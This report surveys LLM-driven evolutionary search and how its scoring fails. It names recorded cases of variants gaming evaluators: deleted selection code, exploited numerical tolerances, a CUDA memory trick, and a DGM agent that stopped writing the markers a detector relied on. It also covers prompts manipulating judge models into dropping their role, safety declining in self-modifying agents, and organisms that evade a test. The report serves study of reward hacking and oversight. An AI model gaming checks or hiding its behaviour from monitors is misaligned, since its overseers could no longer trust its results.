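These mathematicians reviewed the setup and the results, but very little of what happened in between. They had no strict limits on computing, so they could discard a run and start again. The answers to their problems were also unusually easy to check.

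### Checking the winner or every generation

One view is that people need to check only the final program, because nobody will use the thousands of other variants and a person can read it and run it on new tests. At 400 lines an hour, reading a 1,000-line program takes two and a half hours. Bäuerle and colleagues note that programs are easier to validate automatically than, for example, written hypotheses, but they also recommend that experts monitor and steer the search.

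For example, a mathematician can check AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices without understanding how AlphaEvolve changed the search program that found it. Google DeepMind (2025) called those changes "highly non-trivial", but the mathematician only needs to add up the method's 48 pieces and confirm that the sum matches the required table of numbers.

The opposing view is that people should review each generation, because flaws can build up along a lineage. Zhang and colleagues explain how this could happen in a self-modifying agent. If a change raises the benchmark score but weakens something the benchmark doesn't measure, such as safety, the search will keep it, and later changes will build on it. The agent's code could also become too complex for people to understand. For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues monitored the DGM's code changes. They found no harmful behaviour.

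The evidence on whether programs grow more complex during a search is mixed. In the runs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program for a mathematical problem typically grew by about a third over 100 iterations. Programs for coding contests, which started out long, stayed about the same length. But much longer AlphaEvolve runs often produce programs with thousands of lines.

Reading only the winner's lineage takes less time. Pelleriti and colleagues found that the winner was typically six changes away from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on contest problems. At 20 lines each, those changes would take less than 20 minutes to read. The reviewer could also compare each change with its effect on the score, which makes a suspicious jump easier to find than when reading a single long program.

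A lineage can be incomplete, because the model may have used ideas from other variants in its prompt. The reviewer also needs a saved copy of the lineage, because rerunning the search will not recreate it. Pelleriti and colleagues took the prompts behind 36 record-setting programs and ran each one ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, although the new programs typically reached about three-quarters of the original score.

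Reading the lineage only at the end is also too late to save a run that has gone wrong. If an exploit appears on the first day of a four-day search, the search is likely to select it as a parent, and its descendants may use up much of the remaining budget. Checking the leading variant once a day, as many of the mathematicians did, would limit the waste.

Which view is right depends mostly on what the search produces. A final check is enough for a mathematical object or method that a computer can verify exactly. The check should use different code from the evaluator, or an exploit such as the redefined list could pass both.

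A final check can also work for a program that a company will run many times, but the reviewers need new tests as well as the code. Pelleriti and colleagues scored contest programs on private tests and found that ShinkaEvolve had lowered one program's rating by 1,610 points, even though its public score had improved. A short program, such as the formula that assigns jobs in Google's data centres, is also easy to read in full. For a program with thousands of lines, the lineage helps reviewers see which parts need the most attention.

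People should read the winning prompt and test it on new questions. Reading it can reveal problems that the score doesn't reflect, such as the full name in GEPA's privacy prompt. Reviewing every generation would add little, because the final prompt contains all the text the model will receive.

Reviewing changes during the search matters most for self-modifying agents, because their benchmarks test only a small part of what they can do and they run their new code before the search ends. A check at the end would come too late to prevent any harm that code does during the search. Isolating the agents from other systems reduces that risk, and automated audits can examine changes that people have no time to read.

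At the DGM's original speed, a person could approve every new agent before it became a parent. Approving every attempt would be impractical with ELITE, but most of its attempts never become part of the agent. In the ten-generation run that its developers examined most closely, the agent changed only five times. A person could review those five changes in a few hours, and the search could wait for approval before building on each one.

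## What selection favours when the score is imperfect

When nobody reviews each generation, only the score decides which variants survive. The score of a variant can be written as

*score = true quality + error*

A variant's true quality is how well it does the intended task, and error is everything else that affects its score. Some error is luck, such as getting an easy batch of questions, and tends to disappear in a fresh test. The rest comes from flaws in the evaluator, such as testing a sorting program only on whole numbers. These errors recur on every run, so repeating the same test does not remove them.

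### Picking the maximum

Suppose that variants' true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points, the error in their scores has a standard deviation of 5, and the two are independent and normally distributed. The winner's curse applies here too, so the top scorer's error is usually positive and, on average, accounts for a fifth of its lead, since 5² / (10² + 5²) = 0.2.

The last column of this table covers a different kind of error, a rare exploit that one variant in 2,000 contains:

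| Variants tested | Top score, in points above average | From quality | From ordinary error | Chance that at least one contains the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 28 | 22 | 6 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 36 | 29 | 7 | 39% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 34 | 8 | 98% |

With ordinary errors, a longer search is still worthwhile. The winner's score overstates its quality by more and more, but the quality also rises.

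Rare, large errors are worse. The chance in the last row is

*1 − (1 − 1/2,000)<sup>8,000</sup> ≈ 98%*

If the exploit adds 100 points, a variant that contains it will almost certainly outscore every variant without it, even if it does the task badly. The search will then almost always return a variant without the exploit if it tests 10 variants, but one with the exploit if it tests 8,000. This calculation assumes that every variant has the same independent chance of containing the exploit. Real variants descend from one another, so the true chance could be higher or lower.

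This is an example of Goodhart's law, which *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) states in its common form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The paper's example is a 2021 contest for programs that play the dungeon game NetHack. Winning is so rare that most programs learned from the points the game awards along the way. Many high scorers stayed near the entrance and killed monsters for points instead of going deeper. Dharna and colleagues note that the programs had no information that this behaviour was unwanted.

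Lehman et al. observe in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a 2020 collection of 32 anecdotes, that a loophole in the score is often easier to find than the intended solution. They think exploiting such loopholes is probably the most common way that evolutionary searches surprise the people who run them.

### How one exploit fills a population

An evolutionary search also copies its high scorers, so one exploit can become many. Suppose a population of 40 variants contains one exploit, which outscores everything else. To fill each place in the next generation, the search picks two variants at random and copies the one with the higher score. An honest variant gets the place only if both picks are honest. If *x* is the exploit's share of the population, the chance of that is (1 − *x*)², so

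*new x = 1 − (1 − x)²*

| Round | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit's share | 2.5% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.3% | 33.3% | 55.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% | 99.8% |

The exploit's share almost doubles each round at first and passes 99% in the eighth. In a tournament, an exploit that always wins by one point spreads as fast as one that always wins by a hundred.

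The formula assumes that every copy keeps the exploit intact, that the evaluator scores it the same way each time, and that any variant can be compared with any other. It also gives only an average. If just one variant has the exploit, there is about a 13% chance that the search never picks it in the first round and the exploit disappears. Promptbreeder avoids this loss because it pairs off the whole population and keeps each winner alongside its mutated copy.

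Mutation slows the spread if it damages the exploit. If each copy has a chance *m* of losing the exploit, the new share is (1 − *m*) times the share given by the formula. When *m* is 20%, the exploit levels off at 75% of the population, and when *m* is 50% or more, it dies out. However, many searches keep the original variant in an archive, where it can become a parent again and still has the highest score at the end.

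Mutation also affects which exploits do best. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) tested small programs that copy themselves and confirmed that, when mutations are frequent, selection favours the group of related programs with the highest average copying rate, even if another group contains a faster individual. Similarly, an exploit that survives most edits could displace a higher-scoring one that almost any edit breaks.

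Keeping separate populations mainly delays the exploit's spread. If the 40 variants are split into five islands of eight, the exploit takes over its own island in about six rounds but still makes up only a fifth of all variants. Once the search moves a copy to another island, the exploit starts to spread there too.

Rules that protect diversity can keep variants that do not exploit flaws in the score alive longer. A filter that rejects near-copies blocks duplicates of a program containing an exploit, but the same exploit can still spread in programs that otherwise look different. Niches confine an exploit to the kinds of program in which it works. These rules also weaken selection for real improvements. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) groups similar agent designs and chooses parents from the best in each group. The paper notes that the pressure to improve falls towards zero as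 the number of groups grows, while too few groups leave little variety.

None of this changes the final choice if the search returns its highest-scoring variant. The surviving variants that don't use the exploit help only if someone notices it and goes back to them.

### Exploits in 600 recorded runs

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM Research, measured how often exploits win in practice. It analysed 600 recorded runs, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three search methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve). Each run had 200 steps, so each combination produced 8,000 proposed programs, all generated by OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

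Two of the tasks were mathematical. One was packing circles into a square, and the other was the Heilbronn problem, which is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other three came from computer systems: planning how to send data to several places cheaply (Cloudcast), scheduling requests to language models (PRISM), and ordering 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly.

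For transaction scheduling, the highest-scoring program scored about five times as high as the baseline, the best programs from ordinary sampling. Its schedule contained only three of the 300 transactions. The evaluator measured the schedule's throughput but did not reject it for leaving out the other 297.

Oved and colleagues found this by running the programs again and counting the transactions. They didn't need to rerun everything. They went through each run in order and retested a program only if its score would beat the best valid one so far, which took about six tests per run instead of 200. The table shows what each evaluator accepted, and how many runs had such a program as their top scorer:

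| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | A schedule with 3 of the 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that delivers no data | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | A plan that misstates its own cost | 2 of 113 |
| PRISM | A scheduler that serves 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 |

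The evaluators for the two mathematical tasks check that an answer is valid before scoring it. The PRISM logs recorded how many requests each program served, so the researchers could exclude the exploits without rerunning the programs.

Three exploits in 120 runs is a rate of only 2.5%, but people often run a search many times and keep the best result. At that rate, the best of 40 runs would be an exploit about 64% of the time. Removing the scheduling exploits lowered the results of two of the study's three methods. AdaEvolve's lead over sampling fell from 406% to 2%, and OpenEvolve's fell from 14% to 2%.

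The logs also show an exploit spreading within a run. In the worst scheduling run, the top 69 programs were all the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as it. The exploit spread more slowly than in the tournament example, but the search still spent much of its budget on copies of a program that did not do the task.

#### The comparison with sampling

After removing the exploits, Oved and colleagues also asked whether evolution was worth the resources it used, compared with *independent sampling*. In independent sampling, the model writes thousands of programs from the task description alone, without seeing earlier attempts, and the best one is kept.

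Earlier comparisons usually allowed evolution and independent sampling the same number of programs. This favours evolution, which uses more tokens per program because its prompts include the parent program and part of the archive. One evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while one independent sample used between 4,000 and 6,000. For the same number of tokens, independent sampling could produce nearly six times as many programs.

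The next table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling, so 1.05 means that evolution did 5% better. Each range covers the three search methods. The last two columns come from smaller repeats of the study with other models, and a dash marks a combination that the study did not run:

| Task | GPT-5 mini, equal programs | GPT-5 mini, equal tokens | Claude Haiku 4.5, equal tokens | Gemini 2.5 Flash, equal tokens |
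|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

With GPT-5 mini and the same number of tokens, evolution's advantage over sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. In one of the 12, sampling was slightly ahead, though the difference could be due to chance. The other three comparisons were all on the Heilbronn problem, where repeatedly editing a good program continued to help.

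After the researchers removed the exploits, evolution's average advantage was 9% with equal numbers of programs and 7% with equal tokens, a smaller drop than the paper's title might suggest. The largest correction in the study came when the researchers found that the best scheduling program left out 99% of the transactions.

Oved and colleagues say their results understate evolution's advantage. They could compare the methods only up to the number of tokens that sampling had used, which was about a fifth of the way through the evolutionary runs. Evolution was still improving at that point, while sampling had nearly levelled off. The cost of running and recording so many searches also limited the study to five tasks and three methods.

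The results with Gemini 2.5 Flash limit the main finding more seriously. Evolution won all nine of those comparisons by more than 5%, with an average lead of 30%. Oved and colleagues conclude that the value of evolution depends on the model as well as the task. All three models in the study are small ones from 2025, so the study does not show how much evolution adds with the strongest current models.

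### What the score leaves out

Even a score that measures the task perfectly can leave out other properties people care about. If one of these properties lowers the score, selection tends to remove it. For example, an agent that refuses some requests may complete fewer tasks. If the property has no effect on the score, selection doesn't preserve it, so mutations can delete it.

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies this to the DGM. The search can change a safety check in an agent's code like any other part of the code. The problem is greater if an agent can also rewrite the procedure that controls its changes, as Gödel Agent can, because it can then change any safety rule inside that procedure too.

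#### Safety before and after

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured whether agents became less safe as they improved. One of their experiments closely resembles the searches described in earlier sections. It used AFlow, a system that searches over *workflows*, the sequences of steps and model calls that an agent follows. AFlow began with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and spent 20 rounds improving the workflow on ordinary coding problems. The researchers then asked the first and best workflows to write harmful software:

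| | First workflow | Evolved workflow |
|---|---|---|
| Refused the request | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% |

The evolved workflow made three separate attempts at each task, then had the model combine them or choose the best. Nothing in this design looked dangerous, but on harmful requests the model tended to favour the more detailed answer in the last step. In one case, it chose working code for contacting an attacker's server over code that only printed messages simulating the contact.

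Making three attempts at each request may explain much of the fall in refusals. If each attempt refused 36.3% of the time, independently of the others, all three would refuse only 4.8% of the time (0.363³), close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request are unlikely to be fully independent, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But it suggests that making several attempts, a common way to raise a coding score, can weaken refusals without removing any safety check. The DGM also evolved agents that make several attempts and pick the best.

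Shao and colleagues found similar changes in agents that learn by storing notes about past work. One coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, summarised its strategies over three rounds of software tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The notes recorded what had helped with software tasks, which did not include safety, although no search chose among competing variants.

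An agent's safety can decline suddenly. In a customer service simulation, an agent behaved safely for many rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety collapsed.

#### Agents with and without self-improvement

Agents can behave differently between runs, so a before-and-after test may mistake chance for a lasting change. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each self-improving agent with an identical one that could not change itself. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to email, calendars, and health and financial records. After each task, the self-improving agent saw how well it had completed the work, but never a safety score. It could use this feedback to edit its instructions, how it handled memory or its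 tools. The researchers then prevented further changes and gave both agents new tasks that they could complete safely.

On the final set of 720 tests, the self-improving agents completed 47.2% of the tasks, compared with 35.7% for the unchanged agents. They also had 316 safety failures, while the unchanged agents had none. The method deliberately searched for tests on which only the self-improving agent would fail, so this contrast is a misleading estimate of how often self-improvement causes harm.

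A fairer comparison includes every test the search tried, successful or not. The self-improving and unchanged agents each made 3,435 attempts; the self-improving agents failed 1,105 times (32%) and the unchanged agents 833 times (24%). Even this may overstate the difference, since the search kept revising the tests to bring out failures in the self-improving agents. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not represent all possible runs and that they cannot trace each failure to a particular change.

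The individual failures show how a useful change can cause harm later. One agent wrote a tool in which hiding private details was an option instead of the default. Other agents turned a shortcut that suited one task into a rule for all future tasks. Tools and skills produced more failures than instructions or memory did.

Other studies report similar results. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) compared how often attacks succeeded before and after agents built up experience, keeping the underlying model fixed. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that experience from harmless web and household tasks made later attacks more likely to succeed. The survey found evidence of declining safety for every kind of self-modification it examined. It leaves open whether an agent can stay safe through repeated changes without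 human input.

#### A search that left safety about the same

Safety does not always decline when the score does not measure it. Rosser and Foerster ran an evolutionary search over agent designs for 20 generations, scoring them only on reading comprehension or on knowledge and science questions. The designs it found did slightly better on a separate safety test than the starting designs. Rosser and Foerster conclude that leaving safety out of the score did not strongly favour either safer or less safe designs.

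The difference from the AFlow result may come from the tasks. Writing harmful code takes the same skill as writing ordinary code, but answering a dangerous request has less in common with answering multiple-choice questions. The starting designs in *AgentBreeder* also had less safety to lose, since they passed only 18% to 41% of the safety tests in a related experiment.

Adding safety to the score helped, but it gave the search another target to optimise. One design reached 95.2% on the safety test, largely by refusing questions it should have answered. It scored 49.6% on a separate helpfulness test, compared with about 86% for the starting designs.

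### Selection for the ability to keep changing

The DGM also selects for the ability to edit code, regardless of how high an agent scores. Only agents that still have this ability enter the archive, so every parent has it, and it persists over many generations even if it does nothing for the benchmark score.

Zhang and colleagues made the rule pass or fail, so it gives no advantage to agents that are especially good at producing working children. The DGM's formula for choosing parents puts these agents at a disadvantage, because each working child makes its parent less likely to be chosen again. The benchmark may favour agents that are better at editing themselves, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine results suggest that this effect is weak.

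Whether this counts as a goal depends on what the word means. In everyday use, a person with a goal has an outcome in mind and finds new ways to reach it when circumstances change. People chose the outcome when they wrote the DGM's rule, and the rule doesn't require an agent to do either of these things. An agent passes if its file editor works, even if nothing in its code or prompts concerns its future.

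One could tell the difference by asking an agent to remove its own editing tool. If it had only inherited the tool, it should carry out the request like any other programming task. If it had a goal of remaining able to change itself, it might refuse, or hide a second copy of the tool.

Loosely speaking, the lineage behaves as if it had a goal. Someone who assumed that DGM agents "try" to stay editable would correctly predict what the archive contains after 80 iterations. The prediction works because the search discards agents that fail to, so it is little help in predicting what any one agent would do under pressure.

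Selection could still preserve a goal that arose in some other way. If a mutation added the instruction "always protect your ability to edit your own code" to an agent's prompts, the language model might follow it in situations nobody had planned for. The entry rule would favour the instruction if it helped descendants keep working. Such an instruction would be much closer to a goal in the everyday sense, although a person could find it by reading the prompts.

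### Test evasion without reasoning

Selection can also produce behaviour that looks like deliberate deception in programs far too simple to plan it. Lehman et al. recount an example from the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who was studying digital organisms, short programs that copy themselves. He wanted to see how the organisms evolved to withstand harmful mutations, and to isolate this he tried to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster.

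Whenever an organism mutated, Ofria's system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test. The system deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, but later began to rise.

Ofria found that the test always gave the organisms the same inputs, which differed from those in their normal environment. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the test inputs. They seemed dead during the test, so the system let them through, and they then copied themselves quickly in the normal environment.

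Suppose that 1,000 mutations make an organism copy itself faster, and that 999 of them also make it faster in the test. The system deletes those 999. The remaining one happens to make the organism respond differently to the test inputs, so the test doesn't detect the improvement, and the organism's descendants spread because they copy themselves faster than the rest. This can happen without any organism understanding the test.

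Ofria next made the test's inputs random, like those in the normal environment. The organisms could no longer recognise the test, but their copying rate still rose. Some now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow enough to pass the test, and if it passed, it could still copy itself faster later. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the normal environment and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

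This kind of evasion requires a test that repeatedly removes variants, and some variants that behave differently inside the test than outside it. A search over programs or agents can meet both conditions. Its language model may also deliberately write code that recognises a test, which Ofria's random mutations could not do. The finished variant's behaviour does not show whether the model wrote the code deliberately, but the model's written reasoning at the step where the code first appeared might.

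## Recorded cases of variants gaming their scoring

Researchers have described some exploits in enough detail to show which part of the evaluator failed. In the simplest cases, the evaluator scored a result without checking whether the variant had followed the rules.

### Unchecked outputs

While a language model reads a text, it stores intermediate results for every token in a key-value cache. For a long text, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for rules for choosing which tokens' results to discard.

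The goal was a rule that discards most of the cache with little loss of accuracy. The evaluator applied each rule to Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, and scored the model's answers on RULER, a set of long-text tasks such as finding one fact in a long passage. The evaluator set how many tokens each rule should keep but did not count how many it actually kept.

Each program scores the tokens and picks the highest-scoring ones. Suppose five tokens score 7, 2, 9, 4 and 1, and the program may keep two. A standard function lists their positions with the two highest-scoring at the end: 5, 2, 4, 1, 3. The code `[-k:]` then takes the last *k* entries, here 1 and 3. In two of four runs, a mutation deleted `[-k:]`, so the program returned every position and the model kept its whole cache.

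Both programs scored 95.6 on the full benchmark while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache. The model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded. Poudel and colleagues thought these scores were suspiciously close, checked which tokens the programs kept, and found that they had kept every one. With the missing code restored, the programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, both below the 70.6 scored by the best existing method.

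The researchers then made the evaluator count the tokens at every stage of testing. It now marks a program invalid if it keeps the wrong number, regardless of its accuracy. The same kind of check would have caught the program in Oved and colleagues' study that scheduled only three of 300 transactions.

The second failure came in a longer run of 1,500 steps. Only the formula for scoring tokens was supposed to evolve, and the code that picks the best tokens was outside the markers that enclose the editable part of the file. At step 1,073, the leading program scored 90.7 with 83% of the cache discarded, about half a point below the best rule in the paper. At step 1,264, a new leader scored 95.6, but it had lost `[-k:]` again, this time from the code that was supposed to be locked.

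The markers did not protect the code outside them, because OpenEvolve applied edits anywhere in the file. Its standard prompt had no instruction to leave any part alone, and the only notice was a comment in the program. Poudel and colleagues discarded the later result and reported the program from step 1,073. They also proposed a change of about ten lines that would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the markers, and a sentence in the prompt to explain the rule.

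### Approximate mathematics

Mathematicians tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, many of which involve quantities that a computer usually estimates, such as the area under a curve. A variant can score well on these problems by making the estimate wrong.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that AlphaEvolve gamed its scoring on the first problem the team tried. The goal was to find a function that overlaps strongly with a copy of itself, however far the copy is shifted, up to a distance of 1. The evaluator approximated the overlap by numerical integration, which uses a function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always eventually proposed a highly irregular one that exploited this method and got an impossibly high score.

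As a simpler example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve from its height at 1,000 points. A curve with a tall, narrow spike at each of those points has almost no area under it, but the evaluator's estimate will be large because it measures the height only at the spikes.

For the overlap problem, mathematicians had already proved that no function can score above 0.411, so any higher score had to be false. The team says it would now allow only step functions, which are made of flat sections of equal width. A computer can calculate their overlaps without estimating values between sample points. This approach improved the known bounds on several related problems.

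Tao (2025), in *math discovery at scale*, describes another exploit, in a search for polygons in which every corner is the same distance from four other corners. Computers usually store distances with small rounding errors, so the evaluator treated two distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place. If four corners are within a billionth of a unit of one another, their distances from any fifth corner differ by at most a billionth, and an evaluator that ignores differences that small will count them as equal.

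Tao recommends exact arithmetic, or interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain the true value. The evaluator can then score the worst case in that range. For a different problem about points in a plane, the team gave a score of minus infinity to any arrangement with two points too close together or three points almost in a line.

The *moving sofa problem* is to find the largest flat shape that can go around a right-angled corner in a corridor one unit wide. AlphaEvolve generated a path, and the evaluator computed the largest shape that could follow it. An evaluator that checks the shape only at separate moments might miss a part that cuts through the wall between checks. To prevent this, the team counted only the parts of the shape that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout.

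With this stricter score, AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. For a three-dimensional version of the corridor, it also found a sofa that is probably larger than the two earlier candidates, whose volumes the team estimated at 1.74 and 1.77. The strict method guaranteed a volume of only 1.81 for the new sofa, while the team's best estimate was 1.84. A cautious evaluator therefore slightly underestimates a good variant.

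Strict checks can also be slow. For one problem about functions, the team compared a slow evaluator that used exact fractions with a faster one that used rounded numbers, which was less accurate and could accept false solutions.

An approximate check was enough in the search for 593 spheres that all touch a central one, because the team had shown how small the error needed to be. The evaluator added up how much the spheres overlapped. Once the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, the team could use a mathematical result to prove that a solution with no overlap existed nearby.

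### Missing tests and revealing inputs

An evaluator can calculate everything correctly and still test too little. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a square grid so that each row and each column has exactly one uncovered square. A simple method for a grid with *n* squares on each side uses 2*n* − 2 tiles. When *n* is a perfect square, the smallest possible number is

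*n + 2√n − 3*

For the grid in the competition, with *n* = 2025, the simple method takes 4,048 tiles and the best takes 2,112.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, mathematicians asked AlphaEvolve for a program that would work for every *n*, but tested its programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that were optimal for all perfect squares, though one of them performed inconsistently on other sizes. Nothing suggests that this program used a trick, but the score gave no credit for other sizes, so selection did not favor programs that handled them well.

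In other cases, the evaluator gives a variant information that makes the task too easy. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* describes a search for a function that ranks how bad a singularity is. A singularity is a point where a shape is not smooth, such as a sharp tip. Mathematicians try to remove it through a series of steps called blow-ups, and the researchers wanted the rank to fall as the steps proceed.

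The function's inputs included the number of exceptional divisors, a type of geometric piece, that the process had created so far. This number rises as the process continues, so a function can produce a falling rank by counting down as it rises, without measuring the singularity. AlphaEvolve exploited signals of this kind in the first few runs. The researchers also traced some apparently perfect scores to weak tests or faults in the scoring.

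### Measuring code

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia chips. The company wanted kernels that gave the same results as PyTorch, a machine-learning library, in less time. Its evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's and timed the kernel. Sakana AI claimed the system's kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as common PyTorch operations.

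Outside programmers soon tested the published kernels and found that one with a claimed speed-up of about 150 times was about three times slower than PyTorch. The company then acknowledged that the search had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let a kernel avoid the correctness check.

Exploits like this are possible because a chip does not normally erase memory when a program has finished with it. If the evaluator first calculates the right answer with PyTorch and then gives the kernel the same memory for its output, a kernel that writes nothing will appear to have produced the right answer in almost no time.

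People who timed the kernels with separate code found that the evaluator had been wrong about both correctness and speed. Sakana AI said that the system had found other exploits in the benchmark tasks. The company made the evaluation code more robust and began revising its paper and results.

### Detection code within the agent's reach

The DGM's best-known exploit came from an experiment meant to make its agents more honest about using tools. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its prompt became very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool command and a made-up result as ordinary text instead of using the tool. In one example, it claimed to have run six tests that it had not run, printed a log in which all six passed, and said the bug was fixed.

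Sakana AI's web summary, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, presents these false logs as reward hacking. The paper by Zhang and colleagues describes them as *hallucination*, an error by the underlying model, which fits better. The benchmark runs its own tests on the finished code, so a false log does not raise an agent's score. It can even lower the score, because the log is fed back to the model and the agent may then wrongly treat its code as working.

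Zhang and colleagues tested whether the DGM could fix this problem. They gave each agent three tasks from SWE-bench and scored its logs instead of its code. On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for not making up any tool use. If it had made up none, it could earn up to one more for using a tool every time it called the model. The final score, from 0 to 2, was the average over the three tasks. Three tasks seemed enough because a model that makes up tool use on one task is likely to do so on others.

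To detect made-up tool use, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log whenever it used a tool. A model imitating these log entries would copy the markers too, so the detection function looked for markers in text the model had written. The researchers hid this function from agents that were editing themselves, but the code that added the markers was part of the agent, so the agents could edit it.

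The search ran for 150 iterations and produced two notable agents:

| Agent | Score | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Number 96 | 1.67 | Its lineage first improved the records of tool use, then tried several remedies, such as deleting made-up tool results from the model's text |
| Number 114 | 2.00 | After two modifications, its code no longer added the markers |

Agent 96 had partly solved the problem. A score of 1.67 could mean, for example, full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. Deleting a made-up result also removes the text that the detection function looks for, so a higher score alone would not prove that the fix was real. But deleting the result does stop the agent from relying on a test that never ran, and Zhang and colleagues do not count it as an exploit.

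Agent 114 got a perfect score without solving the problem of made-up tool use. It recorded real tool use in a new format that left out the markers the detection function searched for, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still make up tool use, but its text would no longer contain the markers, so the function could not detect it.

The archive records every change, which Sakana AI says made the exploit easy to catch. The company adds that more work is needed to prevent such attempts. Zhang and colleagues report that exploits were more frequent when the agents could see the detection functions, but give no figures.

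### Models as judges

Some evaluators use a language model to judge a variant or to play a part in the test. The variant may then be able to influence its score through the text it writes.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes a guessing game in which AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 points for each correct answer. It lost one point each time it looked up the function's value at an input, and ten each time it asked a simple question of an oracle, a language model that knew the function. The team instructed the oracle never to reveal the whole function. They wanted programs that worked out the answer from useful questions, such as whether the function repeats.

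Each program played with about a hundred hidden functions, which took hundreds of model calls, so the team used a very cheap model as the oracle. The oracle sometimes wrote out the function while answering a question about it, and the highest-scoring programs came to be those that got it to do this fastest. The team then limited the oracle to "yes" and "no", and treated anything else as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the oracle often answered harder questions wrongly. The programs still beat those that could not consult a model, though they were less reliable than the team had hoped.

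In another experiment, the team invented a logic puzzle with three guards and three doors, which hid prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always told the truth, one always lied, and the third told the truth only about the prize behind one particular door. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. The evaluator tried all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, with cheap language models playing the guards, and scored the program by its average winnings.

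Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that would win $110 every time if the guards followed their rules. It averaged only $83 because the models playing the guards could not reliably handle the convoluted questions it required. The search then began changing the wording:

| Questions | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Logically correct strategy | $83 |
| The same idea in clearer words | $93–94 |
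| Attempts to make the guard drop its role | $96–110 |

The program with the perfect score got it by manipulating the guards into answering truthfully, not by solving the puzzle. The evaluator gave a correct solution too little credit and a manipulative one full marks. A guard made of ordinary code would have followed the rules exactly, but writing one that understood any question in English would have been hard.

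A false label can help a variant even if its score is accurate. ACES, a 2024 system by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, searched for varied and difficult programming puzzles. A language model labelled each puzzle with the skills needed to solve it, and the archive sorted puzzles into niches by label. However, comments in a puzzle's code could mislead the model into labelling it incorrectly. A mislabelled puzzle can enter a niche with little competition and survive there. Dharna and colleagues cite this work as evidence that language models can manipulate labelling systems to make their performance look better. Removing the comments before labelling would prevent them from misleading the model.

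Rainbow Teaming, another search from 2024, evolves prompts that cause a language model to give unsafe answers, so that developers can find and fix its weaknesses. It also uses a model to judge whether each prompt has worked. Some evolved prompts got high scores from the judge without producing the unsafe answers the researchers were looking for. These errors fill the results with weaknesses that don't exist, and developers may spend time on those instead of real ones. Checking the winning prompts with a different judge, or having people read the answers, can catch these errors.

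### Intention and accident

A language model might write an exploit on purpose, or write it by mistake and have selection keep it. The missing `[-k:]` could easily have been an accident. It is only five characters long, and programmers make similar slips. In runs of 500 steps, a model that made this mistake once in about 720 edits would produce it in half of the runs:

*1 − (1 − 1/720)<sup>500</sup> ≈ 50%*

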